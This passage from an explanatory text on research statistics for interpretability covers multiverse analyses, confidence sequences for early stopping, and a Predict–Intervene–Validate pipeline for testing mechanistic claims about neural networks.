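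The method has its own weaknesses. All 36 versions use the same 400 prompts, so 30 successes provide much less evidence than 30 independent tests would. The share of versions that succeed is not the probability that the claim is true, and a team can raise that share by adding versions similar to those that worked. Someone also has to decide which analyses are reasonable, and including a weak comparison, such as steering along one random direction, could fill half the table with successes.

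These problems are easier to manage if the team lists the versions in its plan. The team can name one as the primary test and use the others to show how much the result depends on its choices. A multiverse is most useful to readers who disagree with the team about the best settings, because they can look up the result for the settings they prefer.

### Stopping early without inflating the error rate

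A fixed sample size is another restriction that researchers may dislike. If the layer-14 team checks its result after every 40 prompts and stops as soon as the ordinary test is significant, its false positive rate rises from 5% to about 19%. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a way to keep checking without this cost. It replaces the ordinary confidence interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals *C*₁, *C*₂, … for which

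P(*θ* lies in *C*ₙ for every *n*) ≥ 1 − *δ*,

where *θ* is the true average effect and *δ* is the permitted error rate. Because all the intervals are right together with high probability, the team can stop whenever it likes.

The simplest version gives each sample size *n* a share of the error rate, *δ*ₙ = 6*δ*/(π²*n*²), and the shares add up to *δ*. For scores between 0 and 1, the interval extends √(ln(2/*δ*ₙ)/(2*n*)) on either side of the estimate, which is 14 points after 400 prompts. The layer-14 team's scores run from −1 to +1, because a prompt can switch to or away from agreement, so its interval would extend 28 points each way, compared with 5.3 points for the ordinary interval. The wider interval would be too wide to be useful for detecting a rise of 10 points.

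Asiaee therefore prefers a version based on betting. For each possible value *m* of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against *m*. After *n* results *Y*₁ to *Y*ₙ, the gambler has

*K*ₙ(*m*) = (1 + *λ*₁(*Y*₁ − *m*)) × … × (1 + *λ*ₙ(*Y*ₙ − *m*)),

where each bet *λ* depends only on earlier results. If *m* is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval therefore excludes every value of *m* against which the gambler has reached 20. Bets win faster when the results vary little, so the interval narrows sooner.

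Asiaee tested both versions on circuits in GPT-2 Small that help it choose the right name in sentences about two people. Copying the activations of a 13-head circuit from a normal run into a corrupted one restored about 97% of the normal behaviour. The betting method needed 102 runs to establish that at least 90% was restored, and the simpler method needed 1,875. This was a favourable case because the scores were high and consistent. Betting would help the layer-14 team less, since its results vary widely between prompts.

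Confidence sequences also work with a conjunctive criterion. Each condition gets its own sequence at the full 5% level, as in any intersection-union test, and the team stops when all the conditions hold.

They do not replace the plan, however. Asiaee's guarantees apply to a quantity chosen in advance, so a team that scans 32 layers still has to correct for the search. The result also depends on the intervention. In a small image classifier, a simplified version of the network agreed with the original 99% of the time when the test swapped a tenth of the internal units between images, but only 69% when it swapped half. Measuring both figures precisely would not show which test is right. Stopping early also saves little time if all the answers take one afternoon to generate, as in the layer-14 study. It is more useful when each run takes a lot of compute.

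### The Predict–Intervene–Validate pipeline

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, shown at ICML 2026, combines registration with replication on new networks. The pipeline has three stages:

- **Predict.** Researchers derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it before generating the test data and test it on networks they have not examined.
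- **Intervene.** They change the network's weights or hold some of its activations fixed, with controls and several strengths of intervention.
- **Validate.** They check whether the claim still holds under quite different conditions, without adjusting any settings.

Bugaud applied this to Elman networks, small recurrent networks that read a sequence one step at a time and keep a running summary of it. The proposed mechanism concerned dimensions of this summary that do not change with the input. In the first stage, the prediction reached an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new networks. At the registered cut-off, 97.8% of positive predictions were correct, and they covered 92.0% of the positive cases. In the second stage, altering the mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 trials. The claim then held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

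Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds, so the thresholds could reject hypotheses. The survival of the other two is weak evidence by itself, because if all 15 had been false and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least two would have passed 17% of the time. The results on new networks and from the interventions are much more convincing. The count also shows why a plan's pass rate is a poor measure of its quality. Agarwal and colleagues confirmed most of their predictions, probably in part because they had already explored the same models.

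The procedure should carry over to language models better than the numbers do. Bugaud trained 300 small networks, which would be impractical with large language models just to test one claim. Researchers usually have a handful of public models, many of them trained on similar text. Even if a claim holds in five out of five independent models, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 48% to 100%. With 300 out of 300, the lower limit would be about 99%. Large models may also have several mechanisms for the same behaviour, so disabling one might not break it as reliably as it did in the Elman networks.

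Bugaud says the pipeline applies to any mechanistic claim about a population of networks. The layer-14 claim concerns one network, so the first stage uses new prompts instead of new models. The second stage needs few changes. In the third, the team could test the direction on other topics or in longer conversations without retuning its strength.

### Which studies gain most and least

How much a fixed plan helps depends mainly on how many defensible analyses the researchers could have chosen, how large the effect is relative to the noise, and who will rely on the answer.

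| Kind of study | Gain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Causal test of a named direction, feature or circuit | Large | There are many possible settings, and new prompts are cheap |
| Test of a probe or steering vector that others will use | Large | A false positive affects everyone who relies on the tool |
| Claim that an effect is absent or negligible | Large | The margin means little if the team chose it after seeing the result |
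| Expensive run that few others can repeat | Large, especially with outside review | Reviewers can find flaws before the team spends the money |
| Effect that appears under almost any settings | Small | A table of all the analyses is about as convincing |
| First survey of the features in a new model | Small | There is no hypothesis to test yet |
| Exact calculation from public weights | Small | Anyone can repeat it and get the same answer |

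A study can move between these rows. For example, a survey may find a feature that seems to control refusals, which leads to a causal claim about that feature. If the researchers set aside some prompts before the survey, they can write a plan for testing the claim after the survey and run the test on unused data.
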